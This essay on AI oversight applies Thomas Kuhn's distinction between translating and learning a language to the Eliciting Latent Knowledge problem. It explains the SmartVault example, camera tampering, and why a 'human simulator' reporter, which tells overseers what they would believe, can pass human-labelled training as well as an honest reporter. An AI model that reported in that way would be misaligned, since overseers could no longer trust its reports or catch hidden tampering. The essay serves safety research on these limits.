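# Translating a Machine's Knowledge or Learning Its Concepts: Two Goals for AI Oversight

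## Machine knowledge and Kuhn's distinction between translating and learning a language

AI oversight means judging whether an AI system's plans and outputs are acceptable. An overseer is a person who does this, possibly with help from other AI systems. Oversight is hard when a system has information that its output does not show, and harder when the system represents that information with concepts that people lack. Overseers can aim for translation, in which the system reports what it knows in concepts people already have, or for lexicon learning, in which they learn the system's own concepts and use them to judge its plans. The contrast comes from the later work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. He held that historians come to understand an abandoned theory by learning its language, and that parts of that language cannot be translated into ours.

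### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has a camera and a great many sensors and actuators. The owner does not know how to operate them well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system does it. At the system's core is a model called the predictor, which uses what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate these predictions, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predictions should be rated highly.

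Some action sequences are simple enough for people to follow, but many are far too complicated, and people can judge those only by the forecast video. A sequence that keeps the thief out can end in the same picture as one that swaps the diamond for a good fake or tampers with the camera. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. Sufficiently complex plans might defeat any number of sensors, and the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

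The predictor, though, had to predict the video correctly. If the camera will show a diamond only because someone has tampered with it, the predictor's computation must take the tampering into account, or its prediction would be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues write that the model "knows" about the tampering, they mean it in this sense, which does not imply that the model is aware of anything.

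They make the point exact by supposing that the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilistic dependence. Some variables may be coarse (whether the diamond is in the room) and others very fine (the voltage on a particular wire). Write v₁ for the video so far, a for the actions, v₂ for the video to come and s for all the other variables together. The predictor fixes v₁ and a, computes the joint distribution of everything else, and puts out only the part that concerns the video:

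P(v₂ | v₁, a) = Σₛ P(v₂, s | v₁, a)

The sum runs over every possible state s, so the output leaves out s, which contains the tampering. Christiano and colleagues grant that real networks are messier than this, but they see no reason why that would make the problem easier, and they want a method that works at least in the simple case.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. In the vault, this means getting the model to report s. A reporter, added to the network, shares the predictor's internal computation and is meant to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With a reliable reporter, the owner could reject every plan for which the answer is "no" without working out how the theft happens. Training may instead produce a reporter that gives whatever answer a person watching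 the video would believe.

The reporter's job is easier the more closely the predictor's ontology matches the human's. An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or a model uses to represent the world. Christiano and colleagues model people as using a Bayes net too, and one of its variables might be the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A simple loop could translate these into the human variable by going through the points, finding the diamond, and checking which of the human options covers that place. An ontology mismatch occurs when the model's ontology has no such simple counterpart for the concepts that overseers care about. Kuhn spent much of his career on roughly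 this problem, but between the ontologies of different groups of people.

### Kuhn's later view of incommensurability

Kuhn (1922–1996) is best known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which is about how one scientific theory displaces another. His interest in language began with a difficulty in reading Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he was a graduate student in the 1940s when he came across passages of Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense, and he could not believe that someone of Aristotle's ability had written them. Part of the trouble was that Kuhn had taken "motion" to mean change of place, while Aristotle's Greek word also covers growth, decay and the coming into being of things. When Kuhn read this and other central words as Aristotle had used them, the text made sense.

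He called such theories incommensurable, a word from geometry. The side and the hypotenuse of an isosceles right triangle have no common unit that measures both exactly, since their ratio is the square root of 2. Anyone can still compare the two lengths to as many decimal places as they like. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, quotes Kuhn making this point against readers who had taken "incommensurable" to mean "incomparable".

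In 1962 Kuhn's idea of incommensurability covered methods, standards and perception as well as words. Sankey traces how Kuhn narrowed it over the next two decades to a claim about language. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled a view that he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had both held from the start. They thought that when the meanings of scientific terms change with the theory, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Kuhn now defended local incommensurability, the view that most of the words two theories share mean the same in both, and that problems of translation arise only for "a small subgroup of (usually interdefined) terms" and the sentences that contain them. For example, two chemists on either side of a scientific revolution can still talk about flasks, candles and weights.

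Kuhn called a community's structured vocabulary its lexicon. Its most important items are kind terms, such as "planet" or "element", which the community uses to classify the world. *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022) contains the finished chapters of his last book. Its *Editor's Introduction* reports his view that a structured lexicon gives its users an ontology and also limits what they can believe, because some beliefs need categories they lack.

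Terms that resist translation can't be defined one at a time either. Kuhn explained why in *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990), a shortened and revised version of his essay *Possible Worlds in History of Science*, using the example of students learning Newton's mechanics. Students starting the subject already have words for bodies, places and times, and enough mathematics to describe acceleration, but they lack "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newton's sense. Definitions barely help. Instead, a teacher shows or describes situations to which a term applies, such as a stretched spring, and others that look similar but to which it does not. Students usually need more than one or two examples. The sentences that accompany the examples include laws of nature, so students learn how to use the word and how the world behaves at the same time. These sentences also contain other new terms. For example, students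 learn Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, before they have fully learned how to use "mass".

A teacher can break this circle in more than one way. One is to use the second law to fix what "mass" means (the more a known force accelerates a body, the less mass it has) and then present the law of gravity as a discovery by astronomers. Another is to define mass through gravity, as the quantity to which the attraction between bodies is proportional, and then present the second law as a result of experiment. Students taught either way pick out the same masses and accept the same laws, and in ordinary work nobody could tell them apart. Kuhn then supposed that astronomers find the Moon's orbit departing from Newtonian theory. Students taught the first way can consider changing the law of gravity, but they cannot change the second law without changing what they mean by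 "mass". For students taught the second way, the reverse is true. The two groups would therefore disagree about which law to revise, although the difference in their training had never mattered before.

A lexicon is also hard to add to. Kuhn's *The Road since Structure* (1991) sets out his no-overlap principle: two kind terms may not share members unless one kind falls under the other, as dogs fall under animals. If a community met a creature that was both a dog and a cat, it would have to redesign part of its classification, because adding a word would not be enough. Kuhn's more realistic case was the duck-billed platypus, which has fur, lays eggs and feeds its young on milk. Eighteenth-century naturalists could not fit it into their classifications, and some suspected a hoax.

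The principle explains why nobody can simply add an old theory's words to a modern vocabulary. Ptolemy counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, Copernicus counted the Earth but not the Sun, and both counted Mars. The two groups therefore overlap without either containing the other, which the principle forbids. A modern astronomer can list the Ptolemaic planets, but she cannot use both senses of "planet" together as names of kinds, each with its own generalisations about how members of the kind behave.

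### Translation and interpretation

Some philosophers objected that a historian who explains Aristotle in modern English has evidently translated him. Kuhn answered that they had confused translation with interpretation. Melogno (2020), in *Interpretación, traducción y comunicación, variedades de la inconmensurabilidad*, explains the distinction. A translator already knows both languages and looks for equivalents, while the meanings of the words stay fixed. An interpreter starts with only one language and has to make sense of what someone has said or written in another.

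Kuhn defined translation strictly, as a nearly mechanical procedure that follows a manual. For each context, the manual lists which string of words in one language can replace a given string in the other without any change in truth. He granted that working translators do something looser and compromise on which aspects of the original to keep. Someone who succeeds at interpretation, by contrast, learns the language and becomes bilingual. Kuhn thought that with enough effort and imagination, a speaker of one language could understand anything that speakers of another can say, but he denied that she could therefore put all of it into her native language.

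### Phlogiston, case by case

Kuhn's 1983 example comes from chemistry. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, the "principle of inflammability", which they thought combustible bodies contained and gave off as they burned. They thought metals contained it too, and that a metal heated in air lost its phlogiston and became a powdery calx, which a modern chemist would call an oxide. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry of oxygen then replaced this account.

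A modern chemist who tries to restate a text from the 1770s sentence by sentence can restate much of it. Kuhn conceded, as Sankey reports, that modern language can specify various applications of the old terms. In the basic substitution, given in Mètode's *Principles, elements and substances*, the absorption of oxygen replaces the release of phlogiston. Joseph Priestley heated calx of mercury and collected a gas in which candles flared and charcoal glowed brighter. According to *Chemical Revolution*, a set of university lecture slides, he named it dephlogisticated air because it seemed to let burning bodies give off more phlogiston than common air did. A modern chemist would translate his term as "oxygen".

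| Eighteenth-century sentence | Modern rendering |
|---|---|
| Burning charcoal gives off phlogiston. | Burning charcoal takes up oxygen. |
| Calx of mercury, when heated, yields dephlogisticated air. | Mercury oxide, when heated, gives off oxygen. |
| Charcoal is rich in phlogiston. | Charcoal combines readily with oxygen. |
| The air in a jar where a candle has gone out is phlogisticated. | The air in the jar has lost some of its oxygen. |

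Every line is serviceable, but nothing in the right-hand column corresponds to phlogiston itself. Giving off phlogiston is translated as taking up oxygen, being rich in phlogiston as having a chemical disposition, and air loaded with phlogiston as air short of oxygen. For each line, the chemist worked out what must have happened in the flask and described it in her own terms, because no single modern phrase could replace "phlogiston" everywhere it occurs.

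Translation loses the reasoning that connected the sentences. An eighteenth-century chemist who knew that charcoal is rich in phlogiston, and that a calx is a metal without it, would expect to get the metal back by heating the calx with charcoal, since the charcoal would supply the missing phlogiston. He would have been right about the result, but a modern chemist expects it for a different reason, which is that charcoal takes oxygen away from the oxide. Translation also loses the old puzzles. Metals usually gain weight when they turn to calx, which was awkward for anyone who believed that they had lost a constituent. Once the translation says that the metal "takes up oxygen", the gain in weight is expected, and a reader who has only the translation won't see why it was a puzzle.

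This reflects a difference in classification. The older chemistry treated a metal as a compound of calx and phlogiston, whereas Lavoisier's treats the metal as an element and the calx as a compound. *Principles, elements and substances* describes the whole upheaval as one in which elements became compounds and many compounds became elements. "Metals are compounds" is false as modern chemists use the words, but the true sentences about oxygen that might replace it do not state what the older chemist was claiming.

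An editor's footnote explaining what phlogiston was would have to call it a principle, and would probably have to explain what older chemists counted as an element. Kuhn, whom Sankey quotes at length, argues that "principle" and "element" are untranslatable too. They form a set with "phlogiston", and a learner must acquire the whole set before using any of its words.

Kuhn's account of the mechanics classroom suggests how someone could learn the vocabulary of phlogiston chemistry. The learner starts from words that both chemistries share, such as charcoal, flame, metal, powder and air. She then works through cases with an old text or someone who already knows the old vocabulary. Charcoal burns almost entirely away, so it is rich in phlogiston. Stone does not burn, so it has little or none. A candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. The same cases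 introduce "principle", the word for a constituent that gives its character to the bodies that contain it. Phlogiston is the handiest example of a principle, and she needs the idea of a principle to understand what phlogiston is, so she learns the two words together. She learns "element" next, by sorting bodies into simple and compound, which depends on which of them contain phlogiston. A fair test is a case she has not seen. If she predicts that charcoal will turn a calx back into metal, and gives the old reason for it, she has learned the vocabulary without needing a modern equivalent for any of the three words.

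### Keeping two languages apart

She now has two ways of talking about chemistry, which Kuhn warned against mixing. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he wrote that people can add a newly learned lexicon to their first one, as historians do for themselves and their readers, but must keep the additions separate and use them for a different kind of discourse. Everyone in a conversation "must know at all times which set of terms is being used". He compared the historian's extra vocabulary with "grue", a colour word made up by philosophers. On the usual definition, it applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things not examined before then. People can learn to apply such a word, but they shouldn't base predictions on it.

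"The Sun is a planet" is true in Ptolemy's lexicon, and "Every planet goes round the Sun" is true in Copernicus's. Someone who picks up both sentences and forgets where each came from can infer that the Sun goes round itself. That mistake is easy to catch because the conclusion is absurd, but other mixtures of the two lexicons will be harder to notice. The *Editor's Introduction* extends the warning from historians to all bilinguals, who must stay aware of which linguistic community they are taking part in at any moment.

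### The same parts in oversight

In oversight, the foreign lexicon is the model's ontology, for instance the variables and dependences inside the predictor. A video predictor has no words, but Kuhn used the term "lexicon" broadly. In a note to *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he wrote that his real concern was with conceptual categories in general, including those that one might reasonably attribute to animals or to the perceptual system. In another, he wrote that it made no difference to his argument how a lexicon had got into someone's head, and that genetics or a skilled neurosurgeon would do as well as teaching. He doesn't mention machines in either note, but he gives no reason to exclude them.

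Who has to learn depends on the goal. Under translation, the reporter is the bilingual. It must translate the predictor's variables into human ones, and the overseer keeps her own concepts. Under lexicon learning, the overseer becomes the bilingual. Her position differs a little from that of Kuhn's historian, who studies a theory that science has abandoned and does not intend to rely on phlogiston. An overseer would learn a model's concepts because the model predicts well, and she would want to use them for live decisions. In that respect she is closer to the student of mechanics, but she has no teacher who already speaks the language. Her examples would have to come from the model itself, from cases in which one of its internal variables takes different values.

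Translation succeeds if every question the overseer asks in her own terms gets the answer that follows from what the predictor knows. In the vault example, if the diamond is gone, the reporter answers "no" when asked whether it is still there. Kuhn would probably have thought this an easy case conceptually. He allowed that terms like "gold" hold nearly the same place in every lexicon and are easy to translate, and a diamond's location seems similar. Christiano and colleagues likewise call the facts in this example fairly straightforward. The vault tests whether a reporter will give the answer the predictor knows when the overseer and the predictor share the concept. If a predictor's forecasts relied on some counterpart of phlogiston, a further question would be whether a true answer exists in human terms.

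Lexicon learning succeeds if the overseer can sort new cases as the model does, follow the inferences it draws from them, and judge its plans, all without translating its concepts into her old terms. Kuhn's two classrooms suggest that agreement on familiar cases is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Two overseers who learned a concept from different examples may apply it in the same way for years and then disagree about the first strange case, which may be the one that matters most in oversight.

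Kuhn's warning also applies here. Suppose one of the predictor's categories covers everything that on camera looks like a diamond on the pedestal, including good fakes. An overseer learns to recognise this category and labels it "diamond present" for convenience. Some weeks later, she reads the label in its ordinary English sense and approves the plan, even though the diamond may be a fake.

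## Whether a concept can be understood without being translatable

Overseers have a real choice between translation and lexicon learning only if people can understand some concepts that their own language cannot express. If there are no such concepts, an overseer who had learned a model's concepts could always write down what they meant in her old vocabulary, and a good enough reporter could have written it for her. Several philosophers thought that there were none, and that Kuhn's talk of untranslatable concepts made no sense.

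### Davidson and Putnam

The best-known attack on the idea of radically different systems of concepts is the philosopher Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). It begins by objecting that people who believe in such systems explain them in ordinary language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but he gave the contents of Hopi sentences in English. Kuhn used the vocabulary of the science that followed a revolution to describe the science that came before it.

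Davidson counted two languages as expressing the same conceptual scheme, or system of categories, if each translates into the other. A foreign scheme would then need a language that does not translate into ours. He first considered the extreme case, in which nothing important translates. Anyone who claims to have found such a language needs some reason other than a translation for calling it a language. Philosophers usually said that it either organises or fits the world, or our experience of it.

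Only a collection of things can be organised. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be baffled if asked to organise the closet itself. Someone who says that two languages organise the world differently must therefore assume that both pick out the same objects, and a language that picks out familiar objects is very like our own. If a conceptual scheme is instead said to fit the evidence, the difficulty is that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so a foreign scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

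Davidson replied that nobody understands truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence in it, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the German sentence on the left. Without translations we would have no such statements, and so could not understand the claim that the foreign scheme was largely true.

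Davidson's argument about partial failure starts from the fact that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and what he believes at the same time. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place. Your companion may have mistaken the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word differently. You can make such judgements only by assuming that he is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. You can attribute any remaining disagreement to his concepts or to his beliefs, and Davidson held that no evidence could force you to choose. If so, saying that older chemists had a different concept of an element adds nothing definite to saying that they held different beliefs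 about metals.

The argument about total failure has little bearing on Kuhn's later position, which concerns small groups of terms in languages that otherwise translate well. Davidson himself wrote that one language may have predicates with no match in another, and that we can make sense of such local breakdowns because so much else translates. The argument about partial failure is more relevant to Kuhn's position, but it doesn't supply the missing translation. A historian may decide that the older chemists shared our concepts and had false beliefs, but she must then state those beliefs. If she writes that they thought charcoal was rich in phlogiston, she has used their word without translating it.

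Hilary Putnam objected in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that if other people's theories were incommensurable with ours, we could think of those people only as "animals producing responses to stimuli" (quoted in Sankey 1991, *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*). He said it was "totally incoherent" to call Galileo's notions incommensurable and then describe them at length. The objection assumes that nobody can understand a foreign concept without translating it. On that assumption, Kuhn's writing about Aristotle's "motion" is evidence that the word can be translated.

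### Understanding without translating

Kuhn rejected the assumption. According to Melogno, he introduced his distinction between interpretation and translation in 1983 partly to answer Davidson and Putnam. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn applied it to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment about "radical translation", in which a linguist works out an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour. On Kuhn's distinction, the linguist is learning the language, and his success would not prove that he could translate it. Kuhn granted that every learnable language might turn out to be translatable, but he said that this needed an argument and that much philosophical discussion had taken it for granted.

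Sankey defends Kuhn by distinguishing translation, a relation between two languages, from understanding, a relation between a speaker and a language. Translation depends on whether one language can form an expression with the same meaning as an expression in the other. That expression may be a long phrase, as Kuhn's claim was never just that single-word equivalents are missing. Because understanding does not depend on translation, a gap in English does not limit what an English speaker can learn. Children learn their first language with nothing to translate it into, and a person who grew up with two languages does not understand either by way of the other.

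This also explains how a historian can describe at length a term that she cannot translate. The vocabularies of the two chemistries are small parts of a much larger natural language, and she can use the rest of it to talk about both. She can write in English that chemists applied "dephlogisticated air" to the gas from heated calx of mercury and list the laws they believed about it. This describes how the term worked without providing another term with the same meaning. She can also compare the two theories, because statements that refer to the same things can conflict even when their words differ in meaning.

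One objection is that if English can explain the old term, then English already translates it. Sankey agrees that this is sometimes true, and that learning the theory's language directly is then optional. But he denies that it must always be true, because some terms may have no explanation independent of their theory. He also considers the objection that charity requires the learner to credit the speakers with true beliefs, which she states in her own sentences and thereby translates. Sankey replies that she can assume the speakers are mostly right without restating anything they say. For scientific theories he would not assume even that, since the history of science is largely one of good but false theories giving way to better ones that are also false. The learner need only suppose that the theorists were rational, meaning that their beliefs were coherent and responded to the evidence they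 had.

Sankey's argument answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not show that any particular concept is untranslatable. Children learn without using a translation, but one could still exist. For evidence of untranslatability, Kuhn's side relies on cases such as phlogiston, for which no one has found an adequate modern phrase.

### Adding the word to English

A critic could also object that English can borrow "phlogiston", as it has, and that the enlarged language then translates the old texts perfectly. Sankey discusses the general principle that anything people can think, they can say in any natural language. He accepts it on condition that natural languages can grow without limit. They have no sharp boundaries and constantly borrow from each other. But unlimited growth makes the principle trivial, because a language that can take in any word can express anything. The vocabulary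 of a single theory cannot grow so freely. Modern chemistry has no place for "phlogiston" as the name of a substance, because according to modern chemistry no such substance exists. Kuhn likewise thought it peculiar to call a vocabulary "enriched" when its users have to keep the new terms apart from the old.

The critic's point changes little for oversight. If a report contains a new word, the overseer has to learn the word before she can use the report, and this is lexicon learning. The remaining choice is whose concepts change and who does the work. Translation requires the people who build the reporter to make it fit the overseer's concepts, and whatever does not fit is lost or distorted. With lexicon learning, the overseer spends her own time learning new concepts and then has to keep two vocabularies apart.

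Adding a word is also much easier than learning one. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine people defining "gloobish" to mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". People can use the word immediately, but it gives them nothing they couldn't get by quoting the system. Cappelen and Dever contrast this with a word that comes to mean the feature itself, which people would want but would find much harder to get. An overseer could define many words like "gloobish" without becoming any better at judging a plan.

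### Alien contents

Kuhn's examples all involve people. Cappelen and Dever argue that the outputs of AI systems could have meanings that no human language expresses, which they call alien contents. In one of their examples, lifespans in a community are falling, and people give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else to find out why. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some places where it is present, including some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known disease or parasite, but it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that no word or phrase of ours picks it out.

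In this case, people would at least know that the system was sorting things into a category, and they might learn the category from examples. Cappelen and Dever's harder case is a map-making system free to redesign its own methods. It might abandon ordinary geometry and combine spatial relations with temporal and political ones, until nobody could recognise the result as a map.

A follower of Quine and Davidson would object that an interpreter can always get some result from radical translation. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt this. First, an interpreter might see that a system was classifying objects intelligently but find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Second, and more seriously, she might be unable to begin, because radical translation requires a subject that has beliefs and desires, acts rationally, or has knowledge, depending on the version, and an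 AI system may meet none of these conditions.

Davidson could accept that such a system has no beliefs and conclude that it has no language either. This would settle very little for an overseer, because the predictor's internal variables affect its forecasts, and therefore the choice of plan, whatever philosophers call them. In principle she also has evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks, since she can give the model any case she likes and read off the value of a variable without first guessing at the model's beliefs. But Cappelen and Dever discuss imaginary systems, and they describe much of their paper as an effort to convince readers that alien contents are possible, which is a separate question from how often real models have them.

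They see two ways of dealing with alien contents, which roughly match the two goals of oversight. In what they call bridging, people look for a content of their own that is close enough to the alien one to be useful. For example, a person who cries "ouch" expresses pain rather than reporting it, but a listener who takes her to mean "I am in pain" loses little. In integration, people acquire the alien content and use it themselves.

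### Long descriptions and convergence

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They write H for the human concepts and M for the machine's, so M−H is the set of concepts that a model uses and people do not yet have. One of their examples is the 37th move in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised people who knew the game, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it reflected a general pattern that people have still not identified. They want people to coin new words (neologisms) for such concepts, and they respond to several views on which this would be unnecessary.

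On one of these views, existing words suffice. People often extend their knowledge by combining things they already know into a longer description, and they could describe a machine's concepts the same way. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may be possible for any concept, but object that it would often be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" and "courthouse".

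That concession separates them from Kuhn. By Sankey's standard, a phrase of any length translates a word exactly if it has the same meaning. If every machine-only concept has such a description, none is untranslatable in Kuhn's sense, and the case for new words rests on the time and effort they save. That could still be decisive, since an overseer with an hour to approve a plan can't use ten terms that each take a chapter to explain.

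A neural network is a computation, so there is always an exact, though long, mathematical description of when any internal feature is active. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers already have this computation, and that nobody thinks having it amounts to understanding the network. Researchers can therefore have a complete restatement of a model's concept in mathematical terms they know and still not understand it, whereas Kuhn's bilingual understands a term she cannot translate. The practical question is whether existing words can describe a concept briefly enough to be usable, and the answer may differ from one concept to the next.

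Another view is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models get larger. Within a few years, language models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry, code and emails, and on this view they came to share more concepts with people as they improved. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it. They also mention adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that people would think trivial but that drastically change a model's response.

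Neither reply is conclusive. A program can outplay people by searching further ahead with familiar concepts, so superhuman results alone do not show that it has new ones. The difference that adversarial examples reveal between models and people may not be permanent. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) reports that image classifiers made robust against such examples also had more interpretable saliency maps, which show the pixels that mattered most to a classification. This is some evidence that the right training can bring a model's categories closer to ours.

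Researchers can look for convergence more directly by checking, roughly, whether items that lie close together in one system's representations also lie close together in another's. If a language model places "king" in relation to "man" much as it places "queen" in relation to "woman", for instance, that would suggest it had recovered some human conceptual structure. Rane and colleagues warn that such correspondences do not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way. Agreement between two models would be even weaker evidence, since models could come to resemble each other without resembling people.

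Agreement between people and machines in how they use a word can also mislead. Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that had learned to associate the label "wolf" with snow in the background. Its answers would have looked right as long as the wolves stood in snow. Convergence on everyday concepts would help with questions such as where the diamond is, but less with plans that rely on something people have not yet discovered, which is where overseers most need help.

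### A fluent speaker without a community

Language models fit Kuhn's picture less well than a video predictor does. They learn from human text and write fluent English, so an overseer can question one in her own language from the start, whereas Kuhn could not question Aristotle. Sankey observes that scientists with rival theories usually share a natural language, which makes it much easier for them to learn each other's special terms. An overseer has the same advantage with a language model.

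A model's fluency can also hide differences between its concepts and ours. Kuhn noticed that he was misreading Aristotle because some passages seemed to be nonsense, and he had the same trouble with the early papers of the physicist Max Planck. The trouble began to clear up when he realised that before 1907 Planck's "energy element" was only a mental division of a continuous range of energy, whereas later physicists read it as an indivisible unit. A model that has learned to write like people will produce few passages that look like nonsense, even if its internal categories differ from ours, so an overseer will have fewer clues that she has misunderstood it.

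Cappelen and Dever argue that even if a system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Rane and colleagues raise the same doubt about ChatGPT's English. They argue that two people can rely on each other's use of "apple" because similar experiences lie behind it, but they do not think people can yet assume that such experiences lie behind an AI system's use of the word.

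Kuhn held that knowing what a word means is knowing how to use it with other members of a language community. A learner of phlogiston chemistry could once have joined the people who spoke its language. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) discusses his earlier picture of scientists on either side of a revolution, who recognise that they belong to different language communities and work to become translators. Each side can correct the other's use of a word. An overseer learning the meaning of a model's internal variables has no speaker to correct them, because the model computes with those variables and does not use them to talk to anyone.

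Whether people could acquire a model's contents at all depends partly on what gives those contents their meaning. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if meaning comes from causal interaction with other users, people might acquire the contents by interacting with the system for a time. If it comes from conventions about trust and truthfulness, people might never acquire them, because AI systems may be unable to take part in such conventions.

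The overseer has a substitute for a native speaker's corrections. She can predict a variable's value in a new case and run the model to check her prediction, as often as time allows. But she has no teacher who knows what beginners get wrong. Kuhn still remembered a lecture in which a block of ice slid across a sheet of glass, a demonstration designed to show motion without force, and he said it had helped him undo his earlier intuitions. The overseer would have to find an equivalent demonstration for each new concept herself, or have another system find it.

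## Reports in human concepts: how a translating reporter works and fails

In translation, the reporter does this work instead of the overseer. Christiano and colleagues expect each variable in the human Bayes net to correspond to some function of the predictor's variables. A reporter that applies these functions can fill in the human net from the predictor's knowledge, then answer a question using the variables a person would have used. They call this reporter the direct translator.

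### A vault of 1,000 cells

Suppose the vault is a cube, ten cells wide, ten deep and ten high. For any given moment the predictor has 1,000 variables, c₁ to c₁₀₀₀, and the value of each is a list of what that cell contains, such as air, steel, a bag or a diamond. The top of the pedestal is in cell 445. The overseer has one variable, H, for where the diamond is. The function f that turns the predictor's variables into hers is short:

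- If some cell contains the diamond but not the robber's bag, H is "in the vault".
- If some cell contains both the diamond and the bag, H is "in the robber's bag".
- If no cell contains the diamond, H is "elsewhere".

The predictor will seldom be certain, so it gives a probability to every arrangement c of the 1,000 cells. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the arrangements for which f gives the same value h. With v₁ for the video so far and a for the actions, as before:

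P(H = h | v₁, a) = Σ P(c | v₁, a), summed over every c with f(c) = h

If each cell could hold one of ten things, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, and f sorts them into three groups. The translator discards nearly everything the predictor has computed, which does no harm if we only want to know where the diamond is.

Training might instead produce a human simulator. This reporter ignores the cells and takes from the predictor only the video so far, the actions and the predicted video v₂. It then uses a person's Bayes net to work out what that person would conclude from them.

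In an ordinary case, the system locks the doors, the robber gives up, and the camera will show the diamond on its pedestal. The predictor puts 98% of its probability on arrangements with the diamond in cell 445 and no bag there, so the direct translator answers "in the vault". For the human simulator, suppose that the overseer gives a plan a 95% chance of keeping the diamond safe before she sees the forecast. She is sure that the camera will show the diamond if it is there, and she allows a 1% chance that the camera will show it even if it is gone. Once she has seen it in the forecast, her probability that it is safe is

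(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9995

The human simulator reproduces this reasoning and also answers "in the vault".

In a tampering case, a complicated plan ends with the robber fixing a small screen in front of the lens. The screen shows a recorded picture of the pedestal. The predictor now puts 97% of its probability on arrangements in which cell 31 contains the screen, cell 445 contains only air, and cell 12, beside the door, contains the bag and the diamond. The direct translator finds the diamond and the bag in the same cell and answers "in the robber's bag". The human simulator has the same picture as before, so if the overseer cannot follow the plan and starts from the same 95%, the simulator makes the same calculation and answers "in the vault" with 99.95% confidence.

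| | Ordinary case | Tampering case |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shows | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal |
| Cell 445 | Diamond | Air |
| Cell 12 | Air | Diamond and bag |
| Direct translator | "In the vault" | "In the robber's bag" |
| Human simulator | "In the vault" | "In the vault" |

The two reporters would give the same answer about some thefts. If the robber put the diamond in his bag in full view of the camera, both would answer "in the robber's bag". They disagree only when a person who saw the video and the actions would get the answer wrong.

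### Why human labels cannot tell them apart

The obvious way to train a reporter is to collect cases that people understand, have them answer questions about each one, and adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault and tamper so crudely that anyone would notice. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible, at first sight, that a reporter trained this way would also answer harder questions honestly, since the predictor already models the situation.

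Suppose people label 10,000 such cases and get every one right. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label. Training changes a reporter in response to its errors, and neither has made any, so another 10,000 labels of the same kind would not help.

Mistakes in the labels favour the wrong reporter. If the thief fooled the labellers in three of 10,000 cases, the human simulator still matches every label, but the direct translator matches only 9,997. Christiano and colleagues think this part of the problem is manageable. Trainers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, or have another model point out how the labellers might have been fooled. They could also recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in disputed cases. Even if every label were correct, though, the two reporters would match the labels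 equally well.

A better plan might be to add correctly labelled examples of tampering that fools people to the training data. A trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to deceive the people watching, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and she exploits one that the observers don't consider, so they decide that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But training could also produce a reporter that reasons in human concepts more thoroughly than any person does and checks all hundred flaws. It would match the operator's labels as well as the translator does, but would fail when the AI found an attack that relied on something missing from the human Bayes net, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory through physics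 that nobody has discovered. Christiano and colleagues also considered changing the human net itself, and did not think that this removed the problem either.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

Since both reporters can behave identically in training, the trainer might look for a difference in how they are built. She could train the reporter to minimise

error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty

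where the penalty measures some feature of the reporter and λ sets how much it counts. With both errors at zero, the reporter with the lower penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues tested such ideas on paper by proposing a penalty and then looking for a possible situation in which it would favour the human simulator. They rejected a penalty as soon as they found one, even an unlikely one, because they wanted a method that works whatever the predictor turns out to have learned.

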